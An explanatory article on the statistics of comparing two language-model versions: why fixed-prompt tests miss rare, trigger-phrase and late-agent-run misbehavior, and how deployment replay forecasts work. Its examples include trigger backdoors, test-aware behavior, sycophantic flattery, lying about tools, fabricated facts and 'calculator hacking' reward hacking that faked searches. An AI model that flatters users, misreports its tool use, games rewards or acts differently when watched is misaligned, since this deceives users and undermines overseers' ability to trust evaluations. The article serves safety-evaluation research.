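# Rare, triggered and long-run behaviors that comparing two language models on fixed prompts misses

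## What a fixed-prompt comparison of two model versions measures

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, continues a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software around it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same question can therefore get different answers. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) treats a model as something that assigns each input a probability distribution over outputs. Each answer is one draw from that distribution, which can include answers that turn up only once in a hundred thousand draws.

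Developers keep replacing these models with updated versions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after its launch, each with new post-training, the stage that turns a model trained on large amounts of text into an assistant. Engineers first train the model on example answers written by people or other models. They then use reinforcement learning, scoring the model's own answers and adjusting it so that high-scoring answers become more likely. They test many small adjustments separately, then merge them into a single candidate. Such an update can make some answers more likely and others less likely on any input, including inputs that nobody had in mind during training.

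When programmers update ordinary software, they can use a "diff" to list every line that changed. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) describes research towards something similar for models, but a developer who has only the answers of two models cannot get such a complete list of changes. The usual substitute is to test the model already in use (version A) and its updated successor (version B) on a sample of inputs.

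### How the comparison runs

The developer chooses a fixed set of prompts in advance and sends each one to both versions, once or a few times. A person, a simple classifier or another language model then judges whether each answer shows the behavior in question, such as giving usable instructions for a weapon. The developer calculates the rate at which each version's answers were judged to show the behavior and compares the two rates.

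OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports a fixed-prompt comparison between the August 15 version of ChatGPT's default model and the version that replaced it on October 3. Language models graded the answers, and the main metric, "not_unsafe", is the share of answers that did not break the relevant OpenAI policy. Using the same prompts for both versions makes their scores comparable. *Alteron*, a 2026 tool for testing successive versions of text classifiers, stores its test set with a cryptographic hash so that anyone can check that it ran every version on identical inputs.

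Because both versions answer the same prompts, the developer can also compare their answers prompt by prompt, which gives more information than the two failure rates. Suppose A and B each fail on 20 prompts. The difference is zero whether they fail on the same 20 prompts or on two sets with no overlap, but in the second case the result changed on 40 prompts. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) separates the net difference from this "churn" because recoveries on some items can offset regressions on others. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) studies "negative flips", which are prompts that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong.

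That study takes one "greedy" response per prompt from each version, which means the software always picks the most likely next token instead of drawing at random. Greedy responses are easy to reproduce, but they are a poor guide to unlikely outputs, because greedy picking almost never produces an answer with a very small probability, and repeating the prompt mostly returns the same text.

Comparing two models on fixed prompts works well for finding common differences. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, compared two releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The share of answers with a formatted table rose from 0.7% in the stable release to 13.9% in the later preview. With 300 prompts, that would be about 2 answers with tables versus 42, a difference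 visible without a statistical test.

The results depend on the judge, however, and a judge assesses only the behaviors it has been told to check, so it can miss even common ones. In April 2025, OpenAI shipped an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. The flattery was common and appeared on ordinary inputs, but OpenAI had no deployment evaluation that tracked sycophancy, and by its own account its offline evaluations "generally looked good". It rolled the update back within days. Judges also make mistakes, which matter more the rarer the behavior is. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, it will raise about ten false alarms for every real case of a behavior that occurs once in 100,000 answers.

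### Why a developer wants the two versions to match

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the first formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into an argument, the evidence for it, an objective (that the system is safe enough) and a scope (the conditions under which the argument holds).

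When a developer updates a model, its earlier safety evidence may no longer apply, because it was gathered on a different model. Gathering all the evidence again takes a lot of work, and updates are frequent. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists addenda and updates for several models in the GPT-6 family alone. Developers therefore have a strong incentive to argue that if version A was acceptably safe and version B behaves like A on the tests, B is acceptably safe too. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) allows for this reasoning through "marginal safety claims", which compare a new configuration with the previous one and can be supported by evidence such as regression tests. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the Future of Life Institute hosts as the *Safety & Security Chapter*, also sets conditions for treating a model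 as "similarly safe or safer", and one of them is that its benchmark scores are no higher than a reference model's.

Some of the old evidence carries over. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that task definitions and scoring procedures often survive a model release, but claims about the model's outputs need new evidence once the tested build changes materially. Comparing the versions on fixed prompts takes the fewest resources of any way to get that evidence. Whether the comparison can support the shorter argument depends on what the two rates measure.

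### The behavior rate, taken apart

Fix a behavior, such as giving a harmful answer, and a model M. Two quantities settle how often users will meet it.

The reference distribution, written D, is the stated population of inputs to which a rate refers, and D(x) is the share of that population that consists of the input x. A rate is close to meaningless without its reference distribution, since the same model can have a rate near zero on cooking questions and a high one on requests written to make it fail. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) estimate misbehavior rates over real ChatGPT conversations, but they exclude temporary chats, business customers, API traffic and conversations with attached files. They therefore say that their estimates best represent this filtered traffic.

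The other quantity is the elicitation probability, which Jones and colleagues define as the probability that an output sampled from the model for a given prompt shows the behavior. A prompt that the model refuses nearly every time may still have an elicitation probability of, say, 0.002, so someone who sends it a thousand times should expect about two harmful answers.

The behavior rate is the share of outputs that show the behavior, and it is the average of the elicitation probabilities, weighted by how often each input occurs:

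rate(M) = Σₓ D(x) × p(behavior | x, M)

The sum runs over every input x in the population. Subtracting the rate of A from that of B gives the real difference between the versions:

rate(B) − rate(A) = Σₓ D(x) × [ p(behavior | x, B) − p(behavior | x, A) ]

Set beside this, the fixed-prompt comparison turns out to compute something narrower. With m prompts in the set, and an accurate judge, each version's measured rate is an estimate of

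(1/m) × [ p(behavior | x₁, M) + … + p(behavior | xₘ, M) ]

which is the same formula with another reference distribution in it, one that gives weight 1/m to each prompt on the list and zero to every other input in the world. If the developer drew the prompts at random from real traffic, the estimate points at the real rate. Often the developer did no such thing. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* system card, the company describes a benchmark that it built around cases where its earlier models fell short, and warns that the error rates do not represent average production traffic. That is a sensible way to build a hard test, and the gap between two versions on such a test can still be informative. It just isn't the gap that users will experience. A further complication, which Williams and colleagues raise, is that models sometimes infer that they are under evaluation and behave differently. An input that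 looks like a test can then have a lower elicitation probability than an ordinary message asking for the same thing.

### Three ways for a difference to drop out of the sum

A behavior can be absent from the measured rate although B shows it to real users, and the formula separates the causes.

The elicitation probability may be tiny on every input. A developer who samples only a few responses per prompt may then miss the behavior even with exactly the right prompts.

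The elicitation probability can also be large, even close to 1, but only on inputs for which D(x) is tiny. These inputs usually share a trigger, a feature of the input that switches the behavior on, such as a phrase, a date, a formatting habit or a topic. Someone may have planted the trigger deliberately, or the model may have learned it by accident in training. If no prompt in the set contains the trigger, the comparison gives zero weight to the inputs that switch the behavior on.

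The remaining case concerns inputs that no single prompt contains. In a conversation, the model's input for its tenth answer is the whole exchange up to that point. When a model works as an agent, using tools such as a web browser or a command line to carry out a task, its input at step 200 includes the previous 199 actions and their results. The whole sequence of messages, tool calls and results in one conversation or agent run is a trajectory. Write u₁, u₂, … for what comes from outside (the user's messages and the tools' results) and a₁, a₂, … for the model's own outputs. The probability of a given trajectory is then a product over its steps:

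P(trajectory | M) = Πₜ q(uₜ | history) × p(aₜ | history, uₜ, M)

Here q describes how the user and the tools behave, given everything so far. The version M now affects the weight of each trajectory as well as the chance of misbehavior at its end. Given the same opening message, A and B will drift into different histories, so the later inputs B receives depend partly on its own earlier outputs. A list of opening prompts covers only the first factor of the product. Long histories recorded from A cover more, but B would have produced different ones. Williams and colleagues, who let a new model write one further response to recorded conversations, call this a single-turn approximation and note that it may miss how user and model adapt to each other.

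### What an evaluator can read

How well an evaluator can estimate an elicitation probability depends on their access to the model. With black-box access they can only send prompts and read answers, so they can't detect a behavior with a probability of one in a million until it happens. White-box access means they can read the model's token probabilities, its activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text) or its weights (the numbers that training sets). Token probabilities alone help a lot, because multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens in a particular harmful sentence gives the chance that the model writes exactly that sentence in reply to a prompt, even if it has never done so. Jones and colleagues point out that this takes a single pass through the model. However, a harmful answer can be worded in many ways, and the probability of one wording can be far below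 the probability of the behavior.

### A running example

Suppose a service handles ten million conversations a day, and its developer tests two model versions, A and B, on a fixed set of 3,000 prompts, each a single opening message. Each version answers every prompt once, with no failures. That set size is typical. Jones and colleagues put evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, compared with billions a day in deployment.

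Unknown to the developer, B differs from A in three respects.

- **The rare harmful answer.** On any prompt at all, one answer in 100,000 from B is harmful. Counting one answer per conversation, that makes about 100 harmful answers a day. The expected number among the 3,000 test answers is 0.03.
- **The trigger phrase.** B misbehaves nearly every time the opening message contains a certain phrase, which occurs in one conversation in a million. About ten users a day get the bad behavior. None of the 3,000 prompts contains the phrase.
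- **The late-run behavior.** When B works as an agent, it starts to misbehave after about 200 tool calls. Nothing about this need be rare. B may do it in every run that gets that far, and no test prompt gets past the first answer.

The measured difference is zero for all three behaviors, but the developer would need to use its budget differently to find each one. Suppose the budget allows 300,000 answers from B. Randomly sampling 100 answers to each of the 3,000 prompts should produce about three of the rare harmful answers. It will never test the trigger phrase, however many times the developer repeats the exercise, because none of the prompts contains the phrase.

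Suppose the developer replaces the fixed set with three million opening messages sampled from real traffic and takes one answer from B to each. The sample should contain about 30 rare harmful answers and about three messages with the trigger phrase. Those three may not stand out among 30 similar-looking failures unless someone sorts the failures by what their inputs have in common. The late-run behavior would still not appear, because the sample contains only first answers.

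## How much a finite sample can say about rare outputs

In the running example, version B gave 3,000 answers and the judge flagged none of them. Medical statisticians often face similar results, because a small trial of a new drug can easily end without a case of the side effect that worries doctors. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to pooling such trials, warns that detecting no adverse events does not show that a drug is harmless. It advises readers to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked, how many patients they studied and for how long.

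Suppose for now that the 3,000 prompts are a random sample of real traffic, each gets one answer, and the judge never makes a mistake. Then only the number of answers matters.

### The bound after zero failures

If the behavior rate is p, one answer is clean with probability 1 − p, and n independent answers are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a completely clean sample would have only a 5% chance:

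(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For small p, this bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p and that of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive the bound for any confidence level by replacing 0.05 with α.

If a test of 3,000 answers finds no harmful ones, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harmful answers is about 0.1%. At that rate, a service with ten million conversations a day could give 10,000 harmful answers daily. The test would still find none about one time in twenty. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000, the chance of finding even one harmful answer among 3,000 is about 3%.

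| True behavior rate | Failures a day in 10 million conversations | Chance of at least one failure in 3,000 answers | Answers needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 95% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 26% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.3% | 3,000,000 |

The last column uses the same formula in reverse, as Carter and Woolson do to plan trials. In their example, the chemotherapy drug cisplatin causes irreversible hearing loss in up to 31% of patients at a certain dose. If seven patients take it with a protective treatment and none loses hearing, doctors can be 90% confident that the rate is now below 31%. Seven patients are enough because the side effect is common. By the same reasoning, showing that a rate is below 1 in 100,000 requires hundreds of thousands of answers. The need for such large samples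 has long limited what testing can show about software that must almost never fail.

The bound is an upper limit, not an estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug regulators use the rule of three to assign a frequency to side effects never seen in the trials, and notes that the result can look higher than the real frequency. A developer who reads "up to 10,000 a day" as a prediction makes the same mistake, since the true number could be zero.

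The rule also applies to subgroups, where the bounds are much looser. If 150 of the 3,000 prompts are about medicine and none of them produces the behavior, the rule only puts its rate on medical questions below 2%.

Suppose A also gave 3,000 clean answers. The measured difference is zero, but B's rate could still exceed A's by as much as 0.1 percentage points, since A's rate could be anywhere down to zero. The developer may have learned a great deal about A from millions of real conversations, but none of them contains an answer from B.

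### Exact intervals when there are some failures

If the judge finds x failures in n answers, the Clopper-Pearson interval gives a range for the true rate. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, apply it to harmful answers. The lower end L and the upper end U are the solutions of

Σ (from k = x to n) C(n, k) Lᵏ (1 − L)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = α/2

Σ (from k = 0 to x) C(n, k) Uᵏ (1 − U)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = α/2

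where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n. L is the rate at which x or more failures would be surprising, and U is the rate at which x or fewer would be. For a 95% interval α is 0.05, split equally between the two ends. With no failures L is zero and U is 1 − (α/2)^(1/n), or about 3.7/n. That is slightly larger than 3/n, because the rule of three spends the whole 5% on the upper end.

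Suppose the developer takes 300,000 answers from B and finds three harmful ones. The estimated rate, 1 in 100,000, equals the true rate, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 2.9 in 100,000. At 10 million answers a day, that range means about 20 to 290 harmful answers.

The lower bound of the interval matters to anyone who wants to show that a model does misbehave. Nazeri and colleagues sampled one model on one prompt at two temperatures, which control how randomly the model chooses tokens. At temperature 0.7 they saw no harmful answers, so the lower bound stayed at zero. At 1.0 they saw four, and the interval jumped with each one. They conclude that plain sampling often gives a useless lower bound when the behavior is rare.

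### A limit on every test

There is a limit to what we can learn from the 3,000 answers alone, however good the judge or the statistical test.

The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. The relevant distance here is between B and a hypothetical twin that is identical except that it never gives the rare harmful answer. Comparing A with B would not isolate that answer, because an update usually changes wording and tone, and a reader could tell the two apart by those alone. The developer needs to know whether the model under test is B or the twin. On any prompt, the total variation distance between their answers is ε = 1/100,000.

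A test reads n answers and decides which of the two models produced them. It can raise a false alarm about the harmless twin or miss the fault in B. A lemma in *Sample complexity of weak-signal latent-variable models* (2026) implies that the probabilities of these two errors add up to at least 1 minus the total variation distance between the two possible sets of n answers. By a standard inequality that Kontorovich (2024), in *On the tensorization of the variational distance*, takes as his starting point, this distance is at most the sum of the distances for the single answers. Therefore

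P(false alarm) + P(miss) ≥ 1 − n × ε

With 3,000 answers, n × ε is 0.03, so the two error probabilities add up to at least 0.97. They add up to 1 for a test that ignores the answers and always declares the model safe. Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues (2026) give the same limit as a success rate in *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions*. If both models are equally likely beforehand, the best possible chance of identifying the right one is (1 + total variation distance) / 2, which here is at most 51.5%.

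Counting failures with a perfect judge is very close to the best any test can do. The chance of seeing the fault in 3,000 answers is 2.96%, and the inequality allows at most 3%.

Each prompt adds its own distance to the sum, so the limit also applies to the trigger phrase in the running example. For that fault, a prompt without the phrase adds a distance of zero, so the sum over 300,000 such prompts is zero.

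A developer needs more than a sample of the model's answers to estimate how often it produces outputs too rare to appear in that sample. They can, for example, use the model's token probabilities, or sample from an altered model that misbehaves more often and correct for the alteration.

### How many answers a comparison needs

A developer needs about 300,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing a 1-in-100,000 behavior at least once. One sighting shows that the behavior exists but gives only a rough estimate of how common it is. After one failure in 300,000 answers, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 1 in 12 million to 1 in 54,000.

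The task is harder if A already misbehaves at a low rate and the question is whether B is worse. Suppose the rate doubles, from 1 to 2 in 100,000, which adds 100 harmful answers a day. A common formula for the number of answers needed from each version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B) ] / (p_B − p_A)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of declaring a difference when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists (80% power). With these rates, n is about 2.4 million answers per version, which should contain about 24 harmful answers from A and 47 from B. Detecting a rise of only 50% takes about 7.8 million answers per version.

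Detecting a doubled failure rate takes about eight times as many answers as seeing a single failure, because chance variation in A's failures can hide B's extra ones. Avital and colleagues give a formula, accurate up to constant factors, for the total variation distance between two sets of n pass-or-fail results. The distance grows in proportion to n while n is small, and later only with the square root of n, so that four times as many answers double it. For failure rates of 1 and 2 in 100,000, the change comes at roughly 17,000 answers. If A never fails, one harmful answer from B is enough to tell the models apart.

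A developer who already knows A's rate precisely from its use still needs about a million answers from B to detect the doubling with the same reliability. Checking 20 behaviors with a 5% false-alarm rate on each gives a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if the checks are independent. The simplest correction, dividing the 5% by 20, nearly doubles the required sample.

These numbers are very different from those model developers usually work with. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a similar formula for comparing two models on a benchmark and shows how to rearrange it to find the smallest difference that a test of fixed size can detect. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) calculates that, in a typical case, detecting a gap of three percentage points between two models takes about 969 questions.

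That calculation benefits from asking both models the same questions. When the models tend to fail on the same difficult items, the shared difficulty cancels out and the difference between them is easier to see. *evalci* (2026), a software library for such comparisons, has a setting for the share of items on which the two models' results are linked in this way. The rare harmful answer in the running example can occur on any prompt, so the two versions have no difficult prompts in common and the benefit disappears.

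### Where real tests fall short of the formula

All of these figures assume the ideal test. Real ones are usually worse, and 300,000 answers can be worth far fewer.

One reason is that developers often get a large number of answers by repeating a small number of prompts. Answers to the same prompt tend to resemble one another, so each repeat adds less information about traffic in general than an answer to a new prompt would. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect,

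design effect = 1 + (k − 1) × ρ

where k is the number of answers per prompt and ρ is the correlation between results on the same prompt. Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the number of independent answers that would be equally informative.

A test with 3,000 prompts and 100 answers to each produces 300,000 answers. If a fault is equally likely on every prompt, ρ is zero and these are equivalent to 300,000 independent answers. Whether the trigger-phrase fault appears depends almost entirely on the prompt, so ρ is close to 1 and the answers are equivalent to about 3,000 independent ones. At ρ = 0.1 they are equivalent to about 27,500, and sampling more answers per prompt could not raise that number above 30,000.

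*evalci* recommends estimating the error by resampling whole prompts with all their answers, because treating repeats as independent understates the error. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* reports simulations with 250 groups of related questions, mostly 8 to 16 in a group. The correct standard errors were about 1.4 to 2.1 times those that ignored the grouping. Since the sample needed grows with the square of the standard error, a developer who ignored the grouping would underestimate the number of questions needed by a factor of about two to four.

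The judge's false alarms can outnumber the real cases of a rare behavior, and they also raise the number of answers needed. Suppose A never gives the rare harmful answer and B gives it once in 100,000 answers. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, 300,000 answers from B produce about three real failures and 300 false alarms. The judge then flags 0.100% of A's answers and 0.101% of B's, and detecting that difference with 80% power takes about 158 million answers per version.

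Using a judge to compare two versions assumes that it makes the same mistakes on both. An update can change the style of the answers. In the comparison by Kempf and colleagues, for example, tables became far more common. If the new style raised the judge's false-alarm rate from 0.10% to 0.11%, the two versions would appear to differ by ten times the real difference. A larger sample would make this false result look more certain.

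People can read the 300 flagged answers and discard the false alarms, so the test can detect much rarer harmful answers. But this review won't find the harmful answers that the judge passed. If the judge misses half of all harmful answers, the developer needs 600,000 answers for a 95% chance of catching at least one.

Testers also have to decide what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports on 9,000 answers per model to 90 prompts. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, produced gibberish 6.10% of the time. Google's Gemma produced essentially none, but answered without refusing 14.14% of the time. Each model's failure rate depends on whether testers count gibberish, non-refusals or both, and so does any forecast of incidents made by multiplying that rate by the number of queries.

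Finally, a hand-picked list of prompts is not a random sample of traffic, so the rule of three bounds only the average elicitation probability of the prompts on the list. Sometimes the bound also holds for traffic, because every prompt on the list is more likely to elicit the behavior than ordinary messages are. That argument covers only dangers that the people who wrote the list thought of.

Reusing the same prompts weakens the evidence further. If a developer corrects the model after each failure and runs the prompts again, the model will eventually pass them all, which shows only that the corrections worked on those prompts. Attackers also choose their prompts deliberately and keep trying. Jones and colleagues give the example of a technique that fails in thousands of test attempts but works after a million attempts in deployment.

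### Ten thousand answers to the same question

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) directly measured how much a single answer per prompt can miss. They used 313 harmful requests from the public benchmark StrongREJECT, such as one for help writing an email that tricks people into revealing their banking details. They sent the requests as written, without any jailbreak (a trick for getting round a model's safety training).

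The study tested five open models that had been through safety training. For each request, it collected one greedy answer and 10,000 answers sampled at temperature 1.0, which gave more than three million sampled answers per model. A small judge model trained for this benchmark scored each answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and scores of 0.75 and above counted as harmful.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
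|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B answered each of 313 requests once, about 5 of the answers were harmful. With 10,000 tries per request, about 232 of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

The models' ranking also changed. With one answer per request, the 8-billion-parameter Llama answered fewer requests harmfully than Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, but with 1,000 answers per request, Llama answered more of them harmfully. Although these are separate models, a developer comparing two versions of one model on a single answer per prompt could likewise pick the wrong version as the safer one.

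The second column shows the share of requests that produced a harmful answer at least once, which can only rise as the number of samples grows. With 10,000 samples, a request with an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 has a 63% chance of being counted. The 74% is therefore not an estimate of how often users get harmful answers, especially since all the requests tested were harmful. Part of the jump comes from switching from greedy to random sampling, and would have appeared with far fewer than 10,000 answers.

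Judge errors could inflate the figures too. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would show a "harmful" answer even for a model that never gave one. The Olmo result limits how much these errors can explain. Only 17.9% of requests showed a harmful answer, so the judge can have wrongly flagged at most about 2 in 100,000 of Olmo's answers, if its errors fell evenly across the requests. It may have made more mistakes on Llama's answers, which are worded differently. At least some of the flagged answers are harmful, though. In one that Angell and colleagues print, Llama-3.1-8B points out that making a fake passport is illegal and then starts to list the steps.

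*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports failure estimates that were near zero with only a few answers per prompt and stabilized after a moderate number of repeats. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) covers prompts to which a model's greedy answer was neither a refusal nor harmful. At temperature 2.0, which makes the choice of tokens much more random, only 0.72% to 1.40% of the sampled answers were harmful, and the paper describes the risk as low. This is compatible with the first finding, because someone who asks such a question hundreds of times would probably get a harmful answer if the risk is spread evenly over the prompts.

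Angell and colleagues also had another model, Grok-3, write 25 paraphrases of each request, with no attempt to make them more effective, and estimated the elicitation probability of each version. For Phi-4, a Microsoft model, the estimate for a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes was about 1 in a million, but for one paraphrase of it the estimate was 19%.

They could not confirm a probability of one in a million by direct counting, since 10,000 answers are far too few, but they did check the high estimates. For each request in a subset of 100, they sampled 100 answers to the original wording and 100 to the paraphrase with the highest estimate. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 11% with the original wording to 61% with the paraphrase for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 5% to 31% for Phi-4.

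Such large differences between wordings mean that the correlation between answers to the same prompt is far from zero. A developer with a fixed budget can therefore estimate the behavior rate over real traffic better by sampling one answer to each of many fresh prompts than by sampling many answers to a few prompts. Repeating a prompt is better for finding out whether a particular dangerous request ever gets through.

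## Replaying real conversations through the new version

The traffic that version A already handles supplies fresh, realistic prompts. OpenAI uses it in a method called Deployment Simulation, which replays recent conversations and has the candidate model write the next reply. Williams and colleagues compared the method's forecasts for several releases with the rates they measured once each model was in use.

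### How a replay works

The developer samples user messages at random from recent conversations with A. For each one, they keep only the conversation up to and including that message (the "prefix"). B then writes one reply to each prefix, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.

An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed yet, and the developer adds any it finds to the list of behaviors to track. The developer then settles on a grading prompt for each behavior and has a judge model grade every reply. The share of replies flagged for a behavior is the forecast of how often B will show it in real use. If the developer releases B, they run the same graders on its real traffic to check the forecast.

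Williams and colleagues write r(X → Y) for the rate at which model X shows a behavior when it answers prefixes from model Y's traffic. They use r(B → A) to forecast r(B), B's real rate after release. The reference distribution is a sample of what users recently sent to A instead of a handwritten list of prompts.

The study drew on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four were "Thinking" models, which write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. GPT-5 Thinking was the judge for 20 behaviors. Eleven were types of disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the rest were forms of deception, such as inventing the results of a tool call.

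### How good the forecasts were

The team publicly registered its forecasts for GPT-5.4 on March 6, 2026, before the release. It then improved its software and registered its final forecasts on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. It made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the real rate is 10 in 100,000, that means a forecast of about 15 or 6.7. The largest errors can be roughly ten times larger. Here are six of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, in flagged replies per 100,000:

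| Behavior | GPT-5.2 in use | Replay forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Lying about tools tripled, and the replay predicted the increase almost exactly. For the last three behaviors, assuming no change would have been more accurate than the replay.

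Williams and colleagues tested that assumption as a rival forecast. They scored each forecast p against the K flagged replies among N real ones with

score = −[ K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p) ] / N

which is lower when the forecast makes the observed count less surprising. The replay scored better on 11 of the 20 behaviors, but its average score was no better than that of the no-change forecast (p = 0.66). It had the smaller error for 8 of the 11 behaviors whose rates moved by a factor of at least 1.5, and for only 3 of the 9 that moved less. That split favors the replay somewhat, because a no-change forecast is by construction off by at least 1.5 in the first group. Before release, a developer doesn't know which group a behavior will fall into.

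The replay did better at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. Over three releases, 13 disallowed-content rates moved by a factor of at least 1.5, and the replay got the direction right for 12 of them (92%). The benchmark that OpenAI built from its earlier models' failures got 7 right (54%). Including the deception behaviors lowers the replay's figure to 84%. With only 13 cases, the Clopper-Pearson interval for the 92% figure runs from 64% to nearly 100%.

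Three of the benchmark's six misses concerned extremist content. None of the four models failed any of the benchmark's extremism prompts, so comparing them showed no change. In real use, the rate of extremist content rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 replies, fell to 0.8 and rose again to 4.6. The replay got all three directions right, but on little evidence. Its estimates of 0.7 and 1.3 per 100,000 came from samples of around 200,000 replies, so they represent only about one and about two flagged replies.

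OpenAI first used these forecasts in a release with GPT-5.4. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes them primarily as a check for concerning regressions, and the results support little more than that use.

### A behavior nobody was looking for

GPT-5.1 showed a new behavior that OpenAI named "calculator hacking", in which the model used its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. This is a form of reward hacking, which means earning reward in training without doing what the developers wanted.

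Few people would think to write test prompts for such a behavior. A replay can reveal it even if the old model's replies don't contain it, because the replay needs only ordinary messages that bring it out in the new model. Williams and colleagues report that their automated audit of a replay would have found the behavior before release, though they call this limited evidence because it concerns one fairly common behavior. For GPT-5.4, the same behavior produced their worst forecast, which was too low by a factor of 21.

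An audit of 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 found no new type of misbehavior. The auditors concluded that any new type occurs in at most about 1 in 35,000 conversations. A type that common should appear about 20 times in the sample, and they assume they would notice any type that occurs at least ten times.

### Two sources of error

A forecast can go wrong because the replay differs from the real product, or because B's users send different messages from A's. Once B is in use, the developer can separate the two by replaying B's own traffic through B:

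r(B → A) / r(B) = [ r(B → A) / r(B → B) ] × [ r(B → B) / r(B) ]

The last factor measures simulation fidelity. A perfect replay of B's traffic through B would reproduce B's real rate, so any difference from 1 comes from the replay. The factor before it measures prompt shift, because the model and the environment are the same and only the prefixes differ. The two errors can partly cancel.

For GPT-5.4, poor fidelity caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect replay, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was software that sampled replies differently from ChatGPT's own. They have since fixed it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the step that removes personal details from conversations may also cause false positives for fabricated facts.

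Prompt shift is harder to eliminate because users' messages change with the season, the news and the product. The typical behavior's rate varied more within one model's period of use than between successive models, although the largest changes came between models. OpenAI also changed its system prompts (standing instructions to the model) during these periods, which complicates the comparison. If the pattern holds, a developer should replay the most recent weeks of traffic.

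In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI removes some of the fidelity error by replaying GPT-5.5 traffic through both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the new models, and comparing the two simulated rates. If the replay inflates both rates by the same factor, the factor cancels in their ratio. It doesn't cancel if the replay distorts one version more than the other, which could easily happen with behaviors that involve tools.

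The median fidelity error had fallen to a factor of 1.2. Disallowed sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and disallowed mental health responses fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI allowed a 10% false-alarm rate on each behavior without correcting for the number of behaviors, so chance could account for one or two changes. OpenAI couldn't check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation too much.

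### Whether a replay looks like a test

Models that recognize a test may behave differently in it, so Williams and colleagues measured how much their replays looked like tests. They gave whole conversations to separate copies of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from real use or from an evaluation. They report that the model classified 5.38% of 300,000 real conversations as evaluations, 5.12% of 224,000 replayed ones, and between 98.9% and 100% of those from conventional tests. The conventional tests were usually recognizable by their format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py.

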